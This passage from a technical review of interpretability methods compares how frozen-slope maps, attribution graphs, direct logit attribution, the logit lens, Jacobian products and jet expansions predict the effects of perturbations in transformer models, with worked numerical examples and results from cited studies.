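Different rules for freezing therefore give different maps that reconstruct the output equally well. Suppose a neuron multiplies $p = 2$ by $q = 3$ to get 6. If we freeze $p$, the slopes for $(p, q)$ are (0, 2), and $0 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 3 = 6$. If we instead halve both true derivatives, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does for gated MLP layers, the slopes are (1.5, 1), and $1.5 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 3 = 6$. But if $p$ rises by 1, the first map predicts no change and the second predicts a rise of 1.5, while the product actually rises by 3.

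SiLU, which current models use, has the same problem. At $x = 1$ the frozen slope is 0.731 and the true derivative is 0.928. At $x = -1$ they are 0.269 and 0.072, so the frozen map makes the neuron's response to a small change almost four times as strong as it should be. The table compares the two predictions for small and large changes.

| Change in x | True change in SiLU | Prediction from the frozen slope | Prediction from the derivative |
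|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.1 | 0.094 | 0.073 | 0.093 |
| −1 to −0.9 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.007 |
| 1 to 0 | −0.731 | −0.731 | −0.928 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.072 |
| −1 to 2 | 2.031 | 0.807 | 0.217 |

The derivative is more accurate for small changes. The frozen slope is exact when the input changes to zero, because it is the slope of the straight line from zero to the current point. Over many layers the errors of either method can add up or cancel, so the table does not show which works better in a whole model.

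Golden states that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input for which it was computed, not at nearby inputs. An earlier version of the work was titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly describes a model with frozen nonlinearities as "locally linear around that input". This wording is easy to misread, because the frozen map is linear everywhere but is guaranteed to agree with the original model only at one point.

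Networks built only from matrices and ReLU, without biases, are locally linear. ReLU's frozen slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, the same as its derivative, so the network's frozen map stays exact until some neuron's input crosses zero. Softmax attention, normalisation and smooth activation functions all remove this guarantee.

Predicting perturbations with a frozen map would also be slow, because each prompt needs a new map. Computing the matrices took about 10 seconds for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B. Golden uses the matrices mainly for interpretation. On the prompt about Marin, the directions in which they act most strongly correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side and "most" and "first" on the output side.

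### Frozen factors and large changes

Although frozen factors get the effects of small changes wrong, they can predict the results of activation patching well. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference between the activations in the two runs that attribution patching uses, but multiplies it by coefficients from frozen maps instead of the true derivatives. Its rules hold constant the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and the nonlinear factor of each activation function, and halve the derivatives where a gate multiplies another signal.

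Jafari and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "After Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the model should continue with "Anna". In each of 100 prompt pairs, the second prompt swaps the two names. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the estimates from ordinary derivatives had a correlation of 0.006 with the effects of real patching. With the frozen coefficients, the correlation was 0.956. The frozen coefficients did better in all eight models tested, and their advantage was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

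They attribute the weakness of ordinary attribution patching to noisy derivatives in deep networks. The straight-line property of the frozen slope may also help, since swapping two names can change activations greatly. The comparison covers only one task, and a correlation does not show whether the predicted effects have the right size. But the comparison does show that an accurate derivative at one point can poorly predict the effect of a large change, and that a cruder slope can do better.

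### Attribution graphs and their perturbation tests

The most detailed test of a partly frozen model is in *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They wanted to follow a model's computation on a single prompt through parts that people can interpret. They studied a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

They replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the MLP outputs, instead of freezing the factors inside each layer. The transcoder has millions of features, but only about a hundred are active at a typical token. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. A feature is zero below a threshold and linear above it, so freezing its slope introduces no error while it stays active.

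When the largest transcoder replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers, the most likely token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts, which excluded those the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. To match the original model exactly on a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run and add back the transcoder's errors as constants.

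*Circuit-Diff* (2026), which uses the same kind of graph, defines these error terms as the part of each MLP output that the transcoder cannot reconstruct. They make the activations and logits match exactly, but they stay fixed under a perturbation. Suppose one entry of an MLP output is 10 and the transcoder produces 8, so the error term is 2. If a perturbation raises the true value to 13 and the transcoder's value to 9, the local replacement model gives 9 + 2 = 11. Its output rises by only 1, while the real layer's output rises by 3.

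An attribution graph shows how the parts of the local replacement model affect each other. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear paths between the two. As in the one-layer expansion, each step of a path either follows a skip connection, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through a head, which multiplies it by an attention weight and $W_O W_V$. The edges that enter a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

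Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each word's first letter. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics" in the original model, the features that promote "DA" became weaker, as the graph had predicted.

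An addition problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a more mixed result. The model normally answers "36+59=" with 95. When the experimenters suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, which matches the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, matching the last digit of 6+6, but the model answered 91.

Freezing attention makes some graphs uninformative. When a sentence mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. Error terms can also hide the computation. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

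Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of perturbations in general. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the original model and recorded how the features after it changed. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. Both quantities were unsigned and only their ranks were compared, so the correlation does not test whether the graph predicts the direction or size of a change correctly.

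A stricter test applied the same perturbation to the original model and the local replacement model and compared the resulting changes in their internal states. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The agreement got worse with every further layer. The direction of the predicted change deteriorated gradually, but its size could become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation divisors are responsible, since in the original model these change with the stream and limit how strongly later layers respond. Their comparison of the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation is inexact, because the local replacement model is sure to match only the original function's value, while even a first-order Taylor approximation also matches its derivative.

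The tests were also easier than a real perturbation because the experimenters held attention patterns fixed in the original model too. They note that the direct effect of one feature on another is then nearly certain to agree with the graph, because both models apply the same fixed weights. Only the indirect effects, through further features, really test the graph. In many interventions, setting a feature to zero did not noticeably change the output, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value.

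*DifFRACT* (2026) builds similar graphs for the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. It tests them in the original model because a graph can be consistent with its own replacement model and still mispredict the original. It reports accuracy comparable to that in *Circuit Tracing*, using a related but not identical ablation test. This test also compares a unitless influence score with the measured effect, so it can show which perturbations matter most but not how much the original model's activations will change.

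## The direct path from a layer to the logits

The simplest way to predict how a vector in the residual stream affects the logits is to ignore its effect on later layers. This leaves only the direct path through the skip connections, the final normalisation and the unembedding. The calculation is called direct logit attribution when applied to a single component's output, and the logit lens when applied to the whole stream at some depth.

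### Direct logit attribution

Write the final stream as $h_L = c_1 + c_2 + \dots$, where each $c_i$ is the embedding or the output of a layer or head. With RMSNorm, the logit of a token $y$ is

$$z_y = \frac{u_y \cdot h_L}{s(h_L)}$$

where $u_y$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, with the learned scales folded in, and $s(h_L)$ is the root mean square of the stream's entries. The divisor depends on all components at once, so the logit doesn't split into separate contributions. But if we hold the divisor at the value $s$ that it took on this prompt, it does:

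$$z_y = \sum_i \frac{u_y \cdot c_i}{s}$$

Each term is the direct logit attribution of one component. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) calls this a fixed-scale approximation. To get the gap between two logits, we replace $u_y$ with the difference between the two tokens' rows.

Suppose the row for "Rome" minus the row for "Paris" is (2, −1), and three components add up to a final stream of (7, 1). The root mean square of (7, 1) is 5.

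| Component | Output | Product with (2, −1) | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 3) | −1 | −0.2 |
| Attention head | (4, 0) | 8 | 1.6 |
| MLP layer | (2, −2) | 6 | 1.2 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 13 | 2.6 |

The contributions add up to the observed gap of 2.6, and the head makes the largest one.

The contributions also add up in real models, up to rounding. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), their sum is within 0.04 of the 4.31 gap between two logits. A layer's small net contribution can hide large opposing ones. The final layer in this example contributes only 0.7 because other features cancel most of the 3.5 contributed by features related to verifying and checking.

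In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) divide one answer's lead over another among all the heads and MLP layers of Qwen3-4B, with an average error of 0.045 nats. They point out that this decomposition is an accounting identity, in which the contributions have to add up to the lead, so the small error does not show what would happen if a component were missing.

### The cost of a fixed divisor

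If we remove the head's output from the final stream in the example, (3, 1) remains, with a root mean square of about 2.24. The gap is then 5/2.24 ≈ 2.24, only 0.36 lower than before, although the head contributed 1.6. The head supplied much of the stream's length, so without it normalisation divides the rest by a smaller number. No later layer is involved, so 0.36 is the true direct effect.

In general, the fixed divisor overstates the direct effect of a component $c$ by

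$$u \cdot (h_L - c)\left(\frac{1}{s'} - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

where $s'$ is the divisor without $c$. (A negative value means that it understates the effect.) The error is zero if removing the component leaves the divisor unchanged.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared each head's attribution to the logit of the correct next token with its direct effect, which is the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. On average, the two differed by 49% of the average size of the direct effect. The error was zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work with constant divisors. They tested single logits, and the error may be smaller for the gap between two similar logits, because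 $u \cdot (h_L - c)$ is then often small.

The problem is clearest for a component that points along the stream. Adding (0.7, 0.1) to (7, 1) makes the stream 10% longer and changes no logit, yet the added component has an attribution of 0.26. *READ* (2026) examines this in a video model that uses a selective scan instead of attention but also has a residual stream and a final normalisation. In that model, 32% to 44% of the direction used to read out a logit lay along the stream, where a small change has no effect.

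For a small perturbation $v$, the derivative of RMSNorm takes this into account:

$$J v = \frac{v}{s} - \frac{h_L\,(h_L \cdot v)}{D s^3}$$

where $D$ is the number of entries in the stream. The first term is the fixed-divisor estimate, and the second removes the part of $v$ that only changes the stream's length. In the example, the derivative predicts that the head is worth 0.14, which is closer to 0.36 than 1.6 is but still less than half of it. The head's output is too large for a derivative at a single point. *READ* meets the same difficulty, since a typical block in its model shifts the stream by 24% of its length, and therefore averages the derivative along the whole shift.

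### The logit lens

For the stream as it stands before layer $m$, the logit lens gives the logits

$$z^{(m)} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_m)$$

The logit lens gives the logits the model would have if all the remaining layers added nothing. After the embedding and the head in the example, the stream is (5, 3), and the lens gives a gap of 7/4.12 ≈ 1.7. The attributions of the same two components add up to 1.4, because they divide by the final size of the stream, while the lens divides by its current size. With RMSNorm, this difference multiplies all logits by the same factor, so it affects the probabilities but not the ranking of tokens.

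The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes direct logit attribution as an extension of it to individual components.

The logit lens is exact at the last layer but mostly fails in early layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) measured how often the top-ranked token was correct at each depth of a 12-block model, over 204,800 tokens. It also used the tuned lens, which passes the stream through a learned affine map before the unembedding.

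| After block (counted from 0) | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The lens can fail because later layers have not yet added the information that determines the answer, or because the stream already contains that information in directions that the unembedding does not map to the right token. The tuned lens can correct only the second problem, and it recovers up to 8 percentage points. Most of the shortfall at early layers remains, so in this model it is probably due to computation that later layers have yet to do, or to information that no affine map can extract.

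The lens's predictions from early layers can be little better than arbitrary. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the lens's top-ranked tokens in early layers mostly come from the least frequent group of tokens, which is also by far the largest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used the lens to look for tokens related to quirks deliberately trained into models. In a 16-layer model, the results were almost always no better than noise at layer 7 but far better at layers 14 and 15.

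The lens also works less well in some model families. In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) used KL divergence to measure how much the lens's output distribution differs from the model's. Averaged over all layers, the divergence was 5.0 for GPT-2 Small, 6.3 to 8.7 for the Qwen 3 models, and 10.5 to 19.3 for the Gemma 3 models.

A token's low probability under the lens is weak evidence that the output token is still undetermined. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), the probability of a word that the prompt told the model to avoid stayed near zero through block 21 of 28, whether or not the model later used the word. The study concludes that the model had not yet "decided", but the word could already have influenced the stream in directions that the lens cannot read. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information that later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token, and that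 later layers may overwrite a token that does.

### What the direct path leaves out

Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as $W_U(a + R(a))$, where $a$ is a head's output and $R(a)$ is everything that the later computation adds, and calls the two terms the direct and the indirect effect. (The formula leaves out normalisation.) For a perturbation, though, we have to subtract what the later layers would have added anyway. The total effect of $a$, compared with an output of zero, is

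$$W_U a + W_U\left[R(a) - R(0)\right]$$

Attribution keeps only the first term. This measures the direct effect without any assumption about the later layers, but using it to estimate the total effect assumes that the second term is zero for the logits in question. That assumption can hold even if the later layers respond to $a$, as long as their responses cancel or do not affect those logits.

Erasure violates this assumption. Suppose the head in the example writes (4, 0), and a later layer reads this and writes (−4, 0). With a divisor of 5, attribution assigns 1.6 to the head and −1.6 to the later layer, so the head seems to support "Rome" and the later layer seems to oppose it. But if we ablate the head, the later layer has nothing to erase, and the gap stays the same. Janiak and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 with the erased head in GELU-4L.

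Attribution makes the opposite error for components that mainly provide input to later ones. Gao and Gao studied prompts that list sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence to label. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 blocks, about twenty heads in blocks 10–23 write each example's class into the stream at the position of that example's label. "Reader" heads in blocks 21–29 then compare these classes with that of the new sentence and bring the matching label to the last position. Heads in blocks 30–35 turn the reader heads' output into logits.

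The twenty heads that write the classes contribute nothing directly to the answer, because they write at earlier positions. The readers write at the last position, but their direct contribution is small. With twelve examples in the prompt, the correct label led by 0.68 nats on average. Attention in blocks 30–35 contributed 0.66 nats to this lead, and attention in blocks 21–29 contributed only 0.14.

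When Gao and Gao flipped the class, the lead swung by 1.33 nats, and attribution assigned 0.36 nats (27%) of the swing to the readers' blocks. In a separate experiment with six examples per prompt, patching in the outputs of just twenty readers from a flipped-class prompt reproduced 60% of the full change. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, attribution assigns an effect to the last component that wrote it, while patching also captures what a component contributes through later ones.

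### Features at different depths

Lee and colleagues tested the direct path on features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite the stream as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Multiplying a feature's direction by the unembedding gives a list of tokens the feature should promote. This is the logit lens applied to one direction, and it includes only the path that bypasses every later layer. Their method, Query Lens, uses the derivative of the logits with respect to the feature's activation, which also includes the paths through later layers.

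To find out which tokens a feature actually promotes, they set it to various strengths while the model continued 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that". They recorded the 25 tokens whose rank rose most and counted how many appeared in each method's top 25. Query Lens found more of these tokens than the direct path in all four models: 15.2% versus 12.6% in GPT-2 Small, 10.6% versus 6.1% in Gemma-3-270M, 9.3% versus 7.8% in Gemma-3-1B, and 9.4% versus 8.3% in Qwen-3-1.7B. Even its best result was fewer than four tokens out of 25.

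The averages don't show that the result reverses with depth. Lee and colleagues sampled 100 features at each of four depths in Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 blocks. They also tried a compromise that includes only paths through at most one later layer.

| Block | Direct path | Paths through at most one later layer | Full derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
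| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

The direct path misses most of what the other two methods find at block 7, but it is the best of the three at block 22. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how much the derivative varies between contexts. They measured the full derivative's variation as 0.89 at block 7 and 0.20 at block 22, on a scale from 0 (the same in every context) to 1 (almost nothing in common between contexts). The direct path does not vary with context. Close to the output, the later layers have so little effect that including them adds more noise than information.

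### Ranking heads and cache entries

Researchers often need only to know which of many components matter most, and a ranking can be useful even if the predicted sizes are wrong. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used the direct path to find heads that retrieve facts from long texts. In their test, one sentence in the text contains the relevant fact, but the answer depends on its meaning and may share no words with it. They score the contribution of each source position $j$ through a head as

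$$\phi_j = u_y \cdot \left(A_{t,j}\, W_O W_V x_j\right)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer token. A head's score is the sum of $\phi_j$ over the relevant sentence, minus what a stretch of the same length contributes on average elsewhere in the text.

They validated the ranking by ablation. Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads of Qwen3-8B reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating 50 heads chosen by the strongest earlier method, which looks for heads that attend to the same token the model generates, reduced it to 0.292. When they replaced the contributions $\phi_j$ in their own score with plain attention weights, ablating the top 50 heads reduced it to 0.148. Ablating heads that raise the correct logit just as strongly but draw on other parts of the text did little damage, so a large direct contribution was not enough to make a head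 important for the task.

Gema and colleagues also rescored the heads of Gemma-3-27B with a tuned lens, which, unlike the direct path, takes later layers into account. The highest scores stayed in blocks 35–60, but rescoring also revealed two heads in block 11 that the direct path had missed. When they ablated only the top few heads, the original ranking led to more damage. The tuned-lens ranking was better only when they ablated many heads.

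The other check was activation patching of one head at a time. Both methods placed most of their ten highest-ranked heads in the upper layers, but they shared only two of the ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues conclude that the heads they select matter as a group, but that the list does not identify heads that matter individually. Patching one head can also understate its role if other heads make up for the change.

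Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, put the direct path to practical use. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which takes up a lot of memory. Removing an entry changes the output of the attention layer that would have read it. Hwang and colleagues calculate this change $\Delta u_l$ for each attention layer $l$ from the original run, add the changes up, and predict the new logits with

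$$\Delta z \approx W_U\, J \sum_l \Delta u_l$$

where $J$ is the derivative of the final normalisation. They then remove the entries that are predicted to change the output probabilities least. The formula ignores every response of later layers to the changed stream.

To test it, they removed many sets of entries from the cache of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the KL divergence between the original and the new output. The predicted divergence had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true one, compared with 0.45 for scores based on attention weights and 0.53 for scores based on the error in each attention output. Scoring each entry separately and adding the scores gave 0.67, so part of the advantage comes from considering all the removed entries together. With 90% of the cache removed, the model scored 61.2 on a long-text benchmark, compared with 41.2 for the method based on attention weights and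 80.2 with the full cache.

The experiment also shows that the final normalisation affects rankings. When Hwang and colleagues left out $J$, with 75% of the cache removed, the score on the same benchmark fell from 73.8 to 71.8, and on longer texts from 66.3 to 63.1. Gema and colleagues leave the normalisation out of their scores because it scales all heads by roughly the same factor at a given step.

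### When the direct path can replace the total effect

Gao and Gao measured how much of the readers' effect bypasses the last six blocks. In Qwen3-4B, patching the twenty readers changed the lead by 1.08 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. The change fell to 0.81 nats when they also held the inputs of the attention layers in blocks 30–35 at their original values, and to 0.39 nats, or 36% of the full effect, when they held the inputs of the MLP layers in those blocks as well. Some of the remaining effect may still be indirect, because the patch could still change the outputs of other layers in blocks 21–29.

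The share was almost the same in SmolLM3-3B, at 37%. In Llama-3.2-3B, holding the inputs of the last six blocks fixed increased the effect from 0.86 to 1.09 nats. Heads with the same role can depend heavily on later layers in one model but not in another, so an experimenter cannot infer the direct share from a component's role.

The direct path approximates the total effect of changes in the last few blocks fairly well, because few layers follow, provided that the change in the final divisor is small or the calculation includes it. For changes in earlier blocks, it can still help to rank many changes, as it did for cache entries, but a rank correlation of 0.77 does not measure the size of any one effect. For a single vector added in the middle of a model, the direct path can miss most of the effect or get its sign wrong, and a better prediction has to include what the later layers do with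 the vector.

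## The first-order effect through all later layers

If an added vector $v$ is small enough, every later layer responds to it almost linearly. We can then replace each layer with a matrix of derivatives and multiply the matrices. The product includes the indirect effect that the direct path leaves out, but it is guaranteed to be accurate only when $v$ is small.

### The Jacobian of a block and of a stack

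Here $f_k$ stands for everything that a whole block adds to the stream, from its attention and MLP layers together. If we add a very small $v$ to $h_k$, the skip connections carry $v$ forward, and what the block adds changes by $v$ times the derivatives of $f_k$. The Jacobian of the block is therefore

$$J_k = I + B_k, \qquad B_k = \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial h_k}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The next block receives $J_k v$ and turns it into $J_{k+1} J_k v$, so the change in the final stream is approximately

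$$h'_L - h_L \approx J_{L-1} \cdots J_{l+1}\, J_l\, v$$

Multiplying by the derivative of the final normalisation and by $W_U$ gives the change in the logits. We compute every $J_k$ at the stream of the original run, so the product depends on the prompt. For a prompt with several tokens, $h_k$ stands for the streams at all positions, and $B_k$ has entries that link earlier positions to later ones through attention. The product therefore includes effects at later positions, which the direct path cannot reach.

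Consider a model with two blocks, no normalisation, and a stream with two entries, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, that starts at $(1, 0)$. Block 1 adds $(0, \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - 0.5))$, using a single neuron that reads the first entry and writes to the second. Block 2 adds $(0, -0.5\,h_2)$, which erases half of the second entry. The output is $h_1 + 2h_2$. In the original run, block 1 changes the stream to $(1, 0.5)$, block 2 changes it to $(1, 0.25)$, and the output is 1.5.

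The neuron's input is 0.5, where ReLU has a slope of 1, so the Jacobians are

$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad J_2 J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The final stream changes by (1, 0.5) per unit change in $h_1$, so the output changes by 1 + 2·0.5 = 2, of which the direct effect is 1. Adding 0.1 to $h_1$ raises the output from 1.5 to 1.7, exactly matching the first-order approximation.

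### Paths through the blocks

Multiplying out the product gives one term for each path through the model:

$$(I + B_2)(I + B_1) = I + B_1 + B_2 + B_2 B_1$$

| Path | Term | Effect on the output per unit change in $h_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Past both blocks | $I$ | 1 |
| Through block 1 only | $B_1$ | 2 |
| Through block 2 only | $B_2$ | 0 |
| Through block 1, then block 2 | $B_2 B_1$ | −1 |
| Total | $J_2 J_1$ | 2 |

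The identity term is the direct effect. The other terms add up to the first-order indirect effect, which is 1 here. The neuron contributes 2, and block 2 reduces this to 1 by erasing half of what the neuron wrote.

A model with $L$ blocks has $2^L$ paths, and *Transforming Rank* (2026) groups them by the number of blocks they pass through. A model with 32 blocks has about 4.3 billion paths. Only 32 pass through exactly one block, while about 601 million pass through exactly 16. But a path through 16 blocks multiplies 16 matrices, so it contributes very little if each $B_k$ is small.

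Suppose each $B_k$ multiplies a vector by 0.1. The whole stack then multiplies it by $1.1^{32} \approx 21$. The direct path contributes 1 to this total, and the paths through one to four blocks contribute 16.7. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) reports a similar concentration in a real 110-layer network with skip connections, where most of the gradient came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

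If each $B_k$ multiplies by −0.1 instead, the total is $0.9^{32} \approx 0.03$. The direct path still contributes 1 and the paths through two blocks contribute about 5, but the other paths cancel almost all of this. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) gives the same warning about cancellation and derives a general bound. If each $B_k$ multiplies a vector's length by at most $\beta < 1$, each block multiplies the length of a perturbation by between $1 - \beta$ and $1 + \beta$. For $\beta = 0.1$ and 32 blocks, the final length is between 0.03 and 21 times the original. This range is too wide to be useful, so we need to compute the actual product.

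### One backward pass for every perturbation

Researchers rarely need the whole matrix. They usually care about one output score, such as the gap between two logits, and for that they can start at the end of the model. Let $g_L$ be the row vector of the score's derivatives with respect to the final stream. The derivatives with respect to earlier streams follow one block at a time:

$$g_k = g_{k+1} J_k = g_{k+1} + g_{k+1} B_k$$

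This is backpropagation, the same algorithm that computes derivatives during training. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) points out that the skip connection passes the first term on unmodified and that the result is the sum over all paths. Each step only multiplies a vector by a matrix, so the computer never has to list the paths or multiply the Jacobians together.

In the example, the derivatives of the output with respect to the final stream are (1, 2). Multiplying them by $J_2$ gives (1, 1), and multiplying that by $J_1$ gives (2, 1). If we add a vector $v$ to the initial stream, the predicted change in the output is the dot product of $v$ and (2, 1). For $v = (0.1, -0.3)$ this is −0.1, and the output does fall from 1.5 to 1.4. For a vector added between the two blocks, we use (1, 1) instead.

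One backward pass predicts the effect of every possible perturbation, at every layer and position, on one score. Predicting the effects on every logit this way takes one backward pass per vocabulary token. Multiplying a single perturbation $v$ by the Jacobians in order, from first to last, instead predicts the effect of that perturbation on all logits.

### How the error accumulates

If we subtract 1 from $h_1$ in the example, the approximation predicts a change of −2. The true change is −1.5, because the neuron switches off halfway. The first 0.5 of the decrease lowers the output by 1, and the second 0.5 acts only through the direct path, so it lowers the output by 0.5.

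In general, the first-order approximation is wrong to the extent that the Jacobian changes between the original stream and the perturbed one. Let $\delta$ be the change in a block's input, and suppose that the block's Jacobian changes by at most $c_k$ per unit of distance. The block's remainder, $r_k(\delta) = f_k(h_k + \delta) - f_k(h_k) - B_k \delta$, then satisfies

$$\lVert r_k(\delta) \rVert \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, c_k \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

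For the one-number layer that computes $h^2/10$, the slope changes by 0.2 per unit of $h$, so the bound is $0.1\,v^2$, which exactly equals the approximation's error.

In a stack, the remainder of each block acts as a new perturbation on all the blocks after it. If $\delta_k$ is the true change in the stream when it arrives at block $k$, the total error has the bound

$$\lVert \delta_L - J_{L-1} \cdots J_l\, v \rVert \le \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} \lVert J_{L-1} \cdots J_{k+1} \rVert \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\, c_k \lVert \delta_k \rVert^2$$

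where the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. An early block's error can therefore matter more than a late one's, since more blocks can amplify it.

The bound requires each Jacobian to change at a limited rate along the way. *When Attribution Patching Lies* notes that softmax and SiLU are smooth enough for this kind of analysis, and so is normalisation, except when the input has almost no variance. ReLU does not qualify, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. If $h_1$ is 0.51 in the example and we subtract 0.02, the remainder of block 1 is 0.01, which would require $c = 50$. Starting closer to the threshold requires a larger $c$. But the approximation has no error as long as the neuron stays on.

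The constants $c_k$ are hard to determine for a real model. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) estimate them for Gemma-2-2B from the largest remainders observed in sampled runs. They also prove a bound of the same form for a model under feedback control, where a controller adjusts the steering vector at every layer to keep the stream close to a reference. In ten test runs, the stream's deviation from the reference stayed below the bound at every layer.

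This is limited evidence about ordinary perturbations, because no controller corrects them. The largest remainder in a sample can also underestimate the true constant, and a valid bound can be far larger than the actual error.

### Jet expansions

The paths in the Jacobian describe how the output changes. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) splits the output itself into paths and keeps the remainder as an explicit term.

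They start from the fact that a later block reads a sum, such as $x_0 + x_1$ for the embedding and the first block's output. A nonlinear function of a sum does not split into one part for $x_0$ and one for $x_1$. Chen and colleagues therefore approximate the block around each part separately, using a jet. The jet of order $k$ at a base point is the polynomial that matches the function's value and first $k$ derivatives there. They evaluate both polynomials at the actual sum and take a weighted average:

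$$f(x_0 + x_1) = w_0\, J^k\! f(x_0) + w_1\, J^k\! f(x_1) + \text{remainder}, \qquad w_0 + w_1 = 1$$

Suppose $f$ is ReLU and its input is the sum of two parts, 2 and −1, so the true output is 1. The first-order jet at 2 has value 2 and slope 1, and gives 2 − 1 = 1. The jet at −1 has value 0 and slope 0, and gives 0. Putting all the weight on the first jet leaves no remainder, while equal weights give 0.5 and a remainder of 0.5. For the parts 1 and −2, all the weight must be on the second jet to leave no remainder. Chen and colleagues prove that networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU have exact first-order expansions, though the right weights vary with the input.

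Repeating this at every block and then at the output gives up to $2^L$ functions from the input tokens to the logits, one for each path. These functions and the remainder always add up to the model's output, because the remainder is defined as the difference between that output and the sum of the functions. The remainder need not shrink at higher orders. A higher-order polynomial is more accurate close to its base point, but the base points here are single parts of the stream and can be far from the whole stream. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the expansion as a way of rewriting the model, not as an approximation with guaranteed accuracy.

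The logit lens is the simplest special case, a zeroth-order jet of the final normalisation and unembedding around a middle layer's stream. In tests on GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and GPT-Neo 2.7B, the cosine similarity between the expanded and true logits, averaged over 100 sentences, was mostly between 0.85 and 1. Cosine similarity ignores errors in overall size, and in some versions of the expansion the weights were fitted to each input, so the results do not show how well a path predicts the effect of a perturbation.

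Chen and colleagues also relate the two kinds of path. If we take the first-order jet of each block at the full stream of one run, the derivative part is exactly the product of Jacobians, with the same $2^L$ terms. They argue that the paths of Veit and colleagues are therefore pieces of a derivative, not independent computations. Each $B_k$ depends on everything in the stream at block $k$, so even a path through a single block depends on what the earlier blocks wrote.

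### Attribution patching

Attribution patching relies on the same backward pass. If activation patching changes an activation $a$ by $\delta$, the estimated change in the score $M$ is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \delta \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken in the run that the experimenter wants to patch. For a head with $\delta = (-3, 4)$ and a gradient of (2, 1), the estimate is −6 + 4 = −2. All the heads in a layer can share this gradient, because the model adds each head's output to the stream with a weight of 1.

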